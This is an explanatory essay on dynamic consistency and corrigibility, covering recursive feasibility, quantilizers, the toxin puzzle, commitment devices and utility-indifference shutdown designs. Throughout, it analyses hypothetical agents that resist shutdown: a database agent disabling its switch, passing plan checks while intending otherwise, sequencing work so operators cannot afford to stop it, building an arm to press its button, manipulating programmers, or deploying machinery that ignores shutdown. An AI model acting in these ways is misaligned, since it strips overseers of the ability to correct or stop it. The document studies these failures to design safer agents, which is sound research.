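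Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if a plan that satisfies the constraints exists at the first step, one exists at every later step. To get it, engineers require each plan to end in a control-invariant set, which is a set of states from each of which some permitted action keeps the system inside the set. To see why this works, suppose the controller has a valid plan of T steps and carries out the first action. The rest of the plan still leads into the set, and adding one more action that stays inside the set makes a new valid plan of T steps. By induction, the controller never runs out of valid plans.

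The controller may switch from the old plan to any other plan that meets the same requirement, so the proof doesn't depend on the agent being resolute. Applying the constraint afresh is also harmless here, because "never enter an unsafe state" is not a quantity that the agent uses up. For the database agent, the designers could require every plan to end with a complete backup and no half-written tables, a state in which the agent can safely stay idle for as long as necessary.

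According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the final set can be small and simple because planning ahead enlarges the region from which the controller can guarantee safety. A related method checks an action by simulating a fixed backup policy from the state the action would lead to, and switches to the backup if the check fails. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) has a theorem of this kind for a linear system with disturbances.

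*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes exact invariant sets for nonlinear systems as extremely challenging, if not impossible, to compute. Engineers can use states of rest instead, but this may drastically shrink the region in which the controller works. If random disturbances have no size limit, a large enough one can also push the system out of any bounded safe region. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) addresses this by letting the controller relax its constraints by the smallest amount that makes a plan possible.

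The guarantee weakens again when the constraint is a limit on total risk. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) finds that recursive feasibility holds only in expectation when the constraint is a required probability of staying safe over an entire mission. The probability of finishing safely rises or falls with what happens during the mission. A controller that started with a 99% chance of staying safe may later have no plan that offers more than 90%.

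### Quantilizers

A different kind of average guarantee limits how far an agent can depart from behaviour people already trust. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might describe what a human would do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main result, which is that the expected cost of relying on the quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of relying on the trusted distribution.

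Carey (2019) states a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if an action a has probability D(a) under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most D(a)/q. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. As long as harm is never negative, expected harm also rises at most tenfold, and this bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

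For tasks with many steps, Carey treats whole policies as the "actions". The agent draws one policy from the top tenth and follows it to the end. If the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the agent's risk is at most one in 100,000. If the agent instead draws again from the top tenth at each step, each draw can multiply the risk by ten. When q is the fraction the agent draws from, the bound over T steps rises from 1/q to (1/q)ᵀ times the trusted distribution's risk. After three steps, the bound is one in 1,000.

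The risk can get that high. Suppose a disaster requires three particular commands in a row, and the trusted operator would issue each one with probability 1/100, for a combined risk of one in a million. If each command is the highest-ranked option at its step, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 picks each one with probability 1/10, and all three with probability 1/1,000. If instead each step's harm depends only on that step's action, and the trusted distribution doesn't depend on earlier actions, the expected total harm still rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

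A resolute quantilizer draws a policy once and keeps it, so the original bound holds. A naive quantilizer loses that bound because it draws again at every step. A sophisticated one loses it too, because predicting its later draws may change how it ranks its first action but doesn't remove the extra factors of ten that come from redrawing.

Sampling whole policies is difficult in practice because designers usually have recorded episodes and no explicit distribution over policies. For a simulated hopping robot, Carey had 3,835 recordings, so the top 1% was about 38. A network trained to imitate those top recordings clearly outperformed one trained on all of them. In the other two environments, a simulated car and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. In all three, they did better on the true objective than an agent that maximised the proxy reward. The theoretical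 bound applies to the exact distribution, not to a network that approximates it.

To let the agent choose at every step, designers can divide the permitted factor among the steps, much as a constrained agent spreads its limit over an episode. A total factor of 10 over three steps allows a factor of about 2.15 per step, so the agent draws from the top 46% each time instead of the top 10%. Over 100 steps, it would have to draw from the top 98% each time and would do little more than imitate the trusted distribution.

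## Keeping to a plan one no longer prefers

So far, every resolute agent has kept the guarantee its designers proved. It does this by acting, at some step, on a plan it would no longer choose. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can do this deliberately and whether doing so would be rational. Much of the debate concerns a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983.

### The toxin puzzle

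Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

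In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. Most people would gladly accept a day's illness for that much money. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You can foresee tonight that you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so you expect not to drink, and a person who expects not to drink doesn't intend to. Forming the intention tonight and planning to drop it in the morning doesn't work either, because that is already a plan not to drink. Kavka concludes that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

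Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. The three types of agent then do as follows:

| Agent | At midnight | In the afternoon | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Intends to drink | Drinks | $990,000 |
| Naive | Intends to drink, and wrongly expects to | Doesn't drink | $1,000,000 |
| Sophisticated | Can't form the intention | Doesn't drink | $0 |

The naive agent does best here because the scanner reads only its present intention, which is sincere. In Counterfactual Mugging, the naive agent got nothing because Omega based its decision on what the agent would actually do. The difference matters to anyone who inspects an AI agent's plans, because a naive database agent could truthfully report at step 0 that it intends to leave its switch alone, pass every check of its current plan, and still disable the switch at step 50.

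### Three defences of following through

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier think it is rational to drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that, on their view, being rational means following the method of deliberation that serves you best, even though that method doesn't always pick the best act at the moment of acting. Someone who can keep to a useful plan gets $990,000, while someone who always picks the best act gets nothing from the billionaire.

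McClennen also tries to show why the later self should cooperate. Piper illustrates the argument in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* with Irene, who wants to diet but knows she will give up. She could have a dentist wire her jaw shut. Her earlier self values sticking to the diet at 5, the wired jaw at 4 and giving up at 1. Her later self values the same outcomes at 3, 1 and 5. If the earlier self can't rely on the later one, she will choose the wire, which the later self likes least. Both selves do better than they would with the wire if the later one sticks to the diet on her own.

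The weak point is the timing, because when Irene is tempted, her jaw is not wired and she is choosing between 3 and 5. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief might motivate her, but an AI agent would have equivalent motives only if its designers built them in.

Gauthier's more exact rule, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), is that you should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since being ill for a day and having the million is better than never getting the money. Gauthier adds that you would surely agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin at eight, if that were the only way to get the million. Deciding to drink the toxin gets you the same money without the night on the couch.

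Gauthier's rule treats promises and threats differently. Suppose a farmer shares the upkeep of a lane with a neighbour and threatens to let it decay if the neighbour stops helping. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the farmer with a ruined lane, which is worse for him than if he had never made the threat, so under the rule he should back down. The neighbour can work this out, so the threat was never credible.

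The rule has a serious gap for safety purposes. The database agent is deployed only if it leaves its switch alone in a test. Being switched off early is worth 4 to it, disabling the switch after the note is worth 5, and not being deployed is worth 0. Under Gauthier's rule the agent accepts shutdown, because 4 is more than 0. If an early shutdown were instead worth −1, because half-finished work counts against the agent, committing to accept shutdown would still be an excellent plan at the start, worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1) = 9.89. But once the note arrived, keeping the commitment would leave the agent worse off than if it had never made one, so the rule would let the agent drop the commitment in exactly the episodes it was meant for.

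In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer promises to return a neighbour's help, but there is a 20% chance that returning it will turn out badly for him. If the neighbour knows that he would break the promise in that case, she won't help in the first place. Gauthier's answer is to judge whole policies instead of single promises. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. This approach could help an agent that does many jobs under one policy, but an agent that runs only once has no other gains to offset the loss.

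Michael Bratman's view is more cautious. In the summary of *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he points out that people have limited time and attention, which counts against constantly replanning from scratch. The same is true of AI agents, because planning uses computing time. But a habit of not reconsidering doesn't protect guarantees about an agent's policy once the agent does reconsider.

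Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, illustrates that case with a person whose rule is to have one glass of wine at dinner, because a second would spoil the evening's work, but who prefers a second glass halfway through the meal. Bratman holds that a present preference normally outweighs an earlier policy, and that ignoring that preference would be "policy worship". But the diner knows that he will regret the second glass and will be glad if he refuses it, which can make it rational to keep to the rule.

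By Bratman's test, the toxin-drinker may change his mind, since nobody would regret keeping the million and staying well. (Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the puzzle.) The test therefore protects a plan only from preferences that will soon pass. An agent that disables its switch to finish a job it values does not change its preference later, so by its own standards it has no reason to regret ending the episode with 5 instead of 4.

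### Should only what lies ahead count?

The main objection to all resolute choice is decision-tree separability, the principle behind Hammond's argument that only what lies ahead should matter. (A post titled *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this rules out memory. Strictly, it doesn't. The agent may use its memory to work out what will happen next, but branches it can no longer reach give it no further reason to act.)

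In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the principle by asking how a resolute agent is supposed to keep to its plan. He finds six answers in the literature and rejects them all. Two are nearly the same, so the table combines them. Its last column lists what a designer might build in each case.

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection | What a designer might build |
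|---|---|---|
| It acts against its present preference | Once it prefers to deviate, the plan no longer serves its ends | A controller that carries out the stored plan whatever the planner now recommends |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | This concedes that the original preferences were faulty | An agent that edits its own goals |
| It becomes unable to deviate | It still has the ability, unless it took an extra step to remove it | Locks on the agent's later actions |
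| It values having kept to the plan | A past decision gives no reason to act now | A reward for following the plan |
| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | If it has no preference either way, switching is not irrational | A rule that settles ties in favour of the old plan |

Gauthier replies to the first objection that following the plan still leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted one. Gustafsson answers that this comparison mattered when the agent adopted the plan but no longer matters when the agent has to act. By then, an agent that doesn't drink the toxin keeps the million and avoids being ill.

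Ken Levy makes a related argument against Gauthier in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009). He accepts that it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, because the intention earns a million dollars, but he denies that this makes drinking it rational, since drinking it earns nothing. In his view, it may sometimes be rational to make yourself do something irrational. Gauthier thinks it is a mistake to accept a theory of rationality that defeats the agent's own aims when one that doesn't is available.

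It is hard to see what evidence could settle this, because both sides agree on what each kind of agent would do and how much money it would end up with, and disagree about which kind should be called rational.

### What a designer needs to know

A designer can leave open whether resolute agents are irrational. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that this question matters little, and that the important questions are whether such agents are possible and whether developers can train them. He considers their possibility undeniable, because it is certainly possible to make a plan and stick to it.

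Thornley's definition of preference makes it easier to see how an agent could be resolute. He says an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered both. Under this definition, an agent can't act against its own preferences, so a resolute database agent is simply one whose choice at step 50 depends on the plan it adopted at step 0. Such an agent is easy to program, even though the dependence is irrational according to separability.

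Training an agent to keep to a plan it no longer prefers is the harder part. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in small grid worlds to be almost perfectly neutral about how long they run. This is encouraging for the idea of training agents to meet conditions from decision theory, but keeping to a plan after a better option appears is a different condition. Training for it would have to include episodes in which the agent has a reason to deviate. If those are rare, an agent can score well overall while failing in nearly all of them.

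The effect of resoluteness also depends on what the agent's plan contains. If the plan is "complete steps 1 to 100" and the operators tell the agent at step 50 to stop, a resolute agent carries on. It stops if the plan is instead a full policy that includes "if told to stop, stop". Designers who want a correctable agent therefore need it to be resolute about a policy that already specifies how to respond to correction. Resoluteness doesn't make up for instructions missing from that policy.

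### Updateless agents

In discussions of AI, the idea closest to resolute choice is updatelessness. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that does what it would have committed to doing before it observed anything about the universe. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a solution to dynamic inconsistency. An early version, UDT 1.0, chose among single actions, while UDT 1.1 chooses among whole policies.

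A resolute agent and an updateless agent behave the same way if they chose a complete policy at step 0 with no relevant knowledge. They can behave differently if they already knew something relevant when they made their plans. Suppose the agent in Counterfactual Mugging is switched on after the coin has landed tails and learns this at once. The best plan from there is to refuse to pay, so a resolute agent makes that plan and keeps to it. An updateless agent pays, because it evaluates its options as if the coin were still in the air, even though it didn't exist before the coin landed.

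They also differ in how the agent keeps to its plan. A resolute agent may rank the options again at step 50 and then ignore the new ranking. An updateless agent can recalculate at every step, but it always calculates from the same starting point, so it gets the same answer each time, apart from ties and mistakes in the calculation.

A policy-level guarantee fits an agent that keeps to its original plan well, because the agent still judges its actions by the standard used in the proof. But the agent may accept worse outcomes for the sake of situations it knows are not real. For example, it could resist shutdown in the present episode, even though resisting leaves it worse off, because a policy of resisting would have benefited it if some earlier event had gone differently.

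In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni objects to the theory on more basic grounds. He favours Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", on which an agent at different times is not, in principle, a single decision-maker. If this view is right, the agent at step 50 has no special duty to act consistently with what it would have decided at step 0.

### The inflation problem

An agent that can't keep to a plan by resolve may still be able to arrange things so that deviating would leave it worse off. The best-known argument for doing so comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government with good intentions and full information can do worse when it is free to choose the best policy at each moment.

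A simple version has three steps. The government announces an inflation rate. Workers and firms then agree on wages, based on the inflation they expect. Finally, the government chooses actual inflation. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − (actual inflation − expected inflation),

and that the harm to society, which the government wants to keep as low as possible, is

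harm = ½ × (inflation)² + 4 × unemployment.

Once wages are fixed, each extra point of inflation reduces unemployment by one point, a benefit of 4. The harm from an extra point grows as inflation rises, and it reaches 4 when inflation is at 4%. So the government's best choice at the last step is 4% inflation, whatever people expected.

| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Harm |
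|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises 0%, people believe it, and it keeps its word | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| The government promises 0%, people believe it, and it breaks its word | 0 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| People foresee that it will choose 4% | 4 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| People expect 4%, but it chooses 0% | 4 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The best result, 16, requires fooling people who understand the government's incentives. If they can't be fooled, the result is either 24 or 32. A resolute government that people know to be resolute gets 24. A naive government sincerely promises 0% inflation, but gets 32 because the public foresees what it will do later. A sophisticated government admits from the start that it will choose 4% and also gets 32. In both of these last cases, unemployment is the same as under the kept promise, but inflation is higher.

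No one's values changed between the announcement and the choice, and the government wants what is best for the public. But the choice people expect it to make later affects the wages they agree on earlier. This breaks the fourth premise of the consistency theorem, as Counterfactual Mugging does. The toxin puzzle has much the same structure, with the scanner in place of the public.

Kydland and Prescott recommended fixed rules that are hard to change. They suggested, for example, that changes to economic policy should take effect only after two years. People would then have time to adjust their expectations, so the government would gain little from a surprise.

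### Foresight without commitment

Something similar can happen inside a single agent. Suppose the database agent can spend 10 minutes each day checking its backups, which saves it 18 minutes the next day. Like the agents in the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, it gives extra weight to the present, counting today's minutes double. The 10 minutes of checking therefore count as 20, more than the 18 it would save, so it doesn't check. A sophisticated agent also knows that it will make the same choice on every later day, whatever it does now. It never checks the backups and never saves any time.

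Judged on the first day, a plan to check every day for ten days is worth 70: −20 for today's check, plus nine days with a net saving of 8 minutes each, plus 18 on the day after the last check. On the tenth day, the agent gets the saving from the ninth day's check, and the plan is worth 2 × 8 + 18 = 34. Judged on any day, the plan leaves the agent better off than never checking. The agent predicts accurately, but it has no way to act on its predictions.

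On the tenth day the agent would still rather skip its own check, which costs 20 and saves 18. Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, notes that when time moves in steps, there is always a last decision like this, which looking ahead can't improve. He then removes this exception with an example in continuous time, where there is no last step. In that example, a sophisticated agent can settle only on doing nothing, at a cost of zero, even though a plan that switches between two extreme settings at shorter and shorter intervals has a lower cost at every moment before the end.

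Zhang compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do badly because they can't trust each other. He finds it odd for an agent to treat its own future self as such an opponent.

For the reward-collecting problems in which sophisticated agents can do exponentially badly, Kleinberg and colleagues show that a designer who removes a small fraction ε of the options beforehand can raise the guaranteed share of the best total to around n^(−ε/2), where n is the size of the problem. That share still falls as problems grow, but far more slowly than it does without the restriction. Offering a larger reward is less reliable. In some of their examples, an agent finishes the task for a certain reward but refuses to start for a larger one, because it foresees that the larger reward would later lead it to take a route that requires more effort.

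### Savings accounts that lock

People do take up commitment devices when offered them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested one with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a savings account. Customers set a date or a target amount and couldn't normally withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, so its main difference from an ordinary account was the restriction on withdrawals.

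Of the 710 customers offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group. That comparison includes customers who turned the offer down, so it doesn't merely reflect keen savers choosing the account. Women whose survey answers suggested more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to sign up, as one would expect of sophisticated agents.

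*Commitment Devices*, a review by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2010), distinguishes "hard" commitments, which carry a financial penalty for failure, from "soft" ones, whose consequences are mainly psychological. Hard commitments can harm the people who make them. In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) offered people in the Philippines a savings plan with regular payments and let them choose their own penalty for stopping. Savings rose on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and lost money. Many of them seem to have known that they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so chose a penalty too small to make them keep up the payments.

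An AI agent that chooses its own restrictions could make the same mistake. Designers should therefore set a penalty by testing what the agent does under temptation rather than by relying on its predictions of what it will do.

### Renegotiation

A commitment device often fails because the people involved later agree to cancel it. In the gym example, a fee of 2 for skipping the session made the agent exercise because, at the gym door, exercising was worth −1 and paying the fee was worth −2.

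But the gym earns nothing from a member who exercises. Suppose it offers at the door to waive the fee for a payment of 0.5. The agent accepts, because −0.5 is better than −1, and the gym gains 0.5. A sophisticated agent foresees this at the start. Buying the membership and then paying for release is worth −1 − 0.5/2 = −1.25, so the agent doesn't buy it, and the fee has no effect.

Kavka considers ways round the puzzle that the billionaire's contract forbids. In one, which avoids this difficulty, you promise someone who would never release you that you will drink the toxin. In another, you sign a contract to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. That contract could be renegotiated, because the party gets nothing if you drink and so should be willing to release you for a few hundred dollars.

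Economists call a contract renegotiation-proof if the parties never reach a point where they would all rather replace it. Few useful commitments meet that standard without help, because a commitment is useful only if it forces someone to do what they would later prefer not to do. A third party who gains nothing from a release can provide that help, as can a physical arrangement that nobody can undo in time, or a required delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a retirement plan that a worker can leave only with a month's notice. By the time leaving takes effect, the spending that tempted her is no longer immediate.

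The same problem affects restrictions on AI agents. Suppose the operators block the database agent's access to the switch controls, and at step 50 the agent reports that it could finish the job a day early with full access. The operators want the job finished, so they may well agree. Each exception can look sensible on its own, but an agent that expects exceptions can plan around the restriction from the start. It is safer if only people who don't benefit from the job can grant exceptions.

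### Who holds the device

In all these examples, someone sets up a device to make a good plan hold, but the same device would also protect a bad plan. Designers can use one to bind an agent, and an agent can use one to bind itself or its designers against a later attempt to correct the agent.

Kydland and Prescott describe how this can happen without any threat. A government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they know that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, and it ends up paying for the defences it had ruled out.

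The database agent could do the same. Suppose that stopping the job at step 60 is worth 3 to the operators. The agent could copy the tables one at a time, so that the data stays readable throughout. Or it could begin all of them at once, so that stopping halfway leaves the records unusable, at a cost of 5. If it chooses the second order, the operators will read their own log at step 60, see that stopping would now cost them more than it gains, and let the agent continue. (An agent might also build a second machine to resist shutdown on its behalf, a case that belongs with the proposals to make agents indifferent to shutdown.)

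The agent in this example never touches the switch. A proof that it leaves the switch alone at every history would still hold, and so would a proof that the switch works whenever someone presses it. The damage follows automatically from the way the agent ordered its work, so the agent doesn't need to be willing to carry out a threat. Under Gauthier's rule, it usually wouldn't be.

A sophisticated agent has the strongest reason to act this way. A naive agent doesn't expect to want anything different at step 50, so it sees no need to prepare. A sophisticated agent that expects the operators to stop it can take precautions at step 1, when nothing looks wrong and no shutdown note has appeared. To rule this out, the designers need a guarantee about how stopping the agent would affect them at each step, such as the earlier requirement that every plan end with a complete backup and no half-written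 tables. They also need to check this guarantee early, because by step 60 the operators would themselves choose to leave the agent running.

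## A shutdown button with compensation

The database agent orders its work so that its operators can't accept the consequences of stopping it, because it expects to lose something if it is stopped. Designers could try to remove that loss with an approach called utility indifference. If the agent's utility function credited it, after a shutdown, with whatever it would otherwise have achieved, the agent would gain nothing by preventing the shutdown.

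*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of an AI system whose motives its makers don't fully understand. Someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the system if it turns against people. An ordinary system that planned to turn against people would first take control of the detonator. A system that valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding would have no reason to do that. To give the system this indifference, its makers need to be able to adjust its utility function, but they don't need to understand that function.

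### Two goals and a correction term

Soares and colleagues put the idea into a simple model. The agent takes a first action, a1, then makes an observation, o, which shows whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action, a2. The designers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The obvious combination, U_N without a press and U_S after one, works only if the agent happens to expect equal utility in both cases.

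A simulation in Holtman (2020), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how exact the balance has to be. The agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production. After the press, it loses 2 for each petrol car, so it builds electric cars instead. At any step it can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. It lobbies for delay if electric cars earn 1.5 or less each after the press, doesn't lobby if they earn exactly 2, and lobbies to bring the press forward if they earn 2.5 or more.

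Designers can't expect to find that balance in advance for a complicated job, so the 2015 formula makes the agent calculate it:

```
U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2)            without a press
               U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1)    after a press

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1]  −  E[U_S | press; a1]
```

E means expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first term of f is the value the agent expects from normal work if it takes action a1 and nobody presses the button. This compensates the agent for the work it misses when the button is pressed. The second term subtracts the agent's expected score on U_S after a press. Without it, the agent would receive both the compensation and the reward for shutting down, and would have an incentive to be shut down. With both terms, a press and no press are each worth E[U_N | no press; a1]. If continuing is worth 10 and a clean shutdown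 scores 0 on U_S, the compensation is 10.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not accept any loss on U_N, however small, just to change the chance that the button is pressed. Until it sees whether the button has been pressed, it behaves like an agent that pursues U_N and believes nobody will press it.

### Re-planning after a press and before one

After a press, the agent chooses its second action to maximize U_S + f(a1). It has already taken its first action, so f(a1) is constant and the best choice is the action with the highest U_S. The resolute, naive and sophisticated agents therefore all shut down. The designers have to stop recalculating f at this point. Otherwise, if an agent ignored the press and scored badly on U_S, the second term of f would subtract that bad score, and the compensation would rise to offset it. Holtman's agent receives its correction only in the step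 when the button has just been pressed.

Before the button is pressed, the result depends on how the compensation changes when the agent learns something. The three-step model leaves this out because the agent acts only once before it sees the button. Suppose the database agent gets news at step 50 about the value of the remaining work. Good news makes continuing worth 30 and bad news makes it worth −10. The two are equally likely, so the expected value of continuing is 10 at the start.

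| | Continuing | After a press, fixed compensation | After a press, recomputed compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After good news | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| After bad news | −10 | 10 | −10 |

With fixed compensation, the agent would give up as much as 20 to block an otherwise certain button press after good news, and as much as 20 to cause a press after bad news. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown, wins the lottery and then has a reason to prevent it.

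Re-planning doesn't cause this. An agent with fixed compensation has one unchanging utility function, so the consistency theorem applies, and its best plan at the start already includes blocking the press after good news and causing it after bad news. If interfering carries no utility penalty, that plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, compared with 10 for leaving the button alone. All three types of agent follow the interfering plan. The designers guaranteed only that a press and no press would be worth the same on average across both kinds of news, and their values differed after each kind.

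Recomputing the compensation makes the agent indifferent again after the news. Armstrong's original version does this with a separate correction for every history up to the event that decides the shutdown. He proves that the agent then stays indifferent as it learns more before that event. Soares and colleagues note that in longer problems f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

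Designers could do the recomputing in two ways, which differ when the agent re-plans. The first is to write all the corrections into the utility function before the episode. The agent then knows at step 0 that a press will be worth 30 after good news and −10 after bad news. No plan for interfering with the button is worth more than 10. Since the utility function never changes, re-planning can't create a reason to interfere, although it can still break ties.

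Alternatively, they could start the agent with compensation of 10 and overwrite that number when the news arrives. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, because it doesn't approve of its later self using a different number. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed after either kind of news. Using compensation of 10 throughout, the agent at step 0 values leaving the button alone at 10 and interfering at 20, before any costs.

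| Agent | At step 0 | At step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Plans to interfere after the news | Interferes as planned, at a cost of up to 10 |
| Naive | Plans to interfere after the news | Is now indifferent, and won't pay anything to interfere |
| Sophisticated | Pays up to 10 for a device that will interfere automatically | Is now indifferent, but the device does its work |

Here the naive agent is the safest of the three. The sophisticated agent is the hardest to detect, because designers who tested its preferences at step 50 would find it indifferent to the button.

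### Managing the news

A separate correction for each history handles information that the agent receives before the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues found another problem, with information that arrives at the same time as the press. In their example, the agent sees the result of a coin toss and whether the button has been pressed at the same moment. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing. The agent can either watch, which is worth 5 on average, or first build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

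With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The correction gives a press the same value, so the agent counts 10 for tails too. It values building the arm at 10 and watching at 5, so it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

The error comes from the conditional expectation, which measures how well things go when the button is not pressed. The agent can raise that figure by moving bad outcomes into the cases where the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

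For the same reason, the agent has an incentive to remove anything that would press the button after *good* news. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it gets something it values highly, it has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that can't reach its button might also commit to doing damage after bad news, so that someone else presses the button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the usual requirement that agents not cause shutdown requests, since its author doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. That exception doesn't cover the arm, because the agent builds it to improve its own expected score, and the outcome it counts as bad news may harm nobody.

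If the agent sees the coin before the press, a correction for each history can help. After tails, the compensation falls to 0, so the agent gains no more from the arm than from watching. But this calculation needs a value for "tails and no press", which a perfectly reliable arm makes impossible. Armstrong had warned that the correction could then involve dividing zero by zero. He advised tying the shutdown to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant.

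These corrections also can't account for facts that the operators learn before the agent does. Suppose the database agent can try a method that nearly always ruins the records, and the operators will see the result first and press the button if it failed. The agent evaluates the method assuming the button is not pressed, in which case the method must have worked. It therefore values the method as if it were certain to succeed.

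Giving normal work and shutdown fixed weights doesn't solve the problem either. Arbital considers an agent that always weights normal work at 75% and shutdown at 25%, however likely the button is to be pressed. If the agent uses conditional expectations, it can buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and behave as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

### Setting the button from outside

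Causal indifference replaces the conditional expectations with expectations under an intervention. The notation do(press), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that something from outside sets the button to "pressed", whatever would normally have caused or prevented a press. The agent then maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

Under do(no press), the arm can't press the button and the coin is still fair. Building the arm is worth 5 on the first term, the same as watching, so the agent won't build it if doing so lowers utility even slightly. The formula needs no compensation because the agent's actions can't change the weight of either case.

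Jessica Taylor describes a physical version in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). A hidden three-sided die decides how the button works. With a very small probability, a mechanism stops the button from going down, and with the same probability, a mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise the button responds to force normally. The agent's utility function counts only the two rare cases, using U_N in the first and U_S in the second. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to do either. If it sees the button go down, it can rule out the first case, which leaves only U_S, and it shuts down.

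This version holds up well under re-planning because the agent has a single fixed utility function over a world that contains a real die, so the consistency theorem applies. News that arrives before the button is pressed may change how valuable the work is, but not the odds of the die, so the agent still has no use for the button, whether the news is good or bad.

Taylor identifies two remaining problems. First, the agent disregards almost everything that is likely to happen, and acts as if whether the button is pressed had no connection with whether people want it pressed. Anyone with more ordinary beliefs could exploit this by offering the agent bets that it would accept.

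The second problem is that people who push the button and find that it doesn't work may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. This is one of the two cases the agent cares about, so it prefers policies that keep people from fighting back, for example by manipulating them. An agent can therefore be completely indifferent to its button and still work against the people who would use it.

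### Subagents, broken buttons and bribes

The most serious fault of the 2015 formula is that the agent won't give up any normal utility to keep shutdown effective. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey shutdown commands lowers normal utility by 1 unit, the agent won't do it, even if machinery that keeps running after a shutdown scores −1,000 on U_S.

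| | Machinery obeys | Machinery ignores shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 10 | 11 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, f | 10 − 0 = 10 | 11 + 1,000 = 1,011 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 11 |

The agent prefers the machinery that ignores shutdown, however large the loss on U_S, because f always cancels that loss. After a press the agent shuts down, as proved, while the machinery keeps running. Arbital presents this as one side of a dilemma. Overwriting the compensation makes the agent inconsistent, but writing the recomputed values into the utility function makes it act before a press as if U_S didn't exist. In the second case, an agent that can change its own code has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

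Causal indifference handles this case correctly because U_S keeps its own weight. Obedient machinery is worth 10 + 0 = 10, and disobedient machinery is worth 11 − 1,000 = −989.

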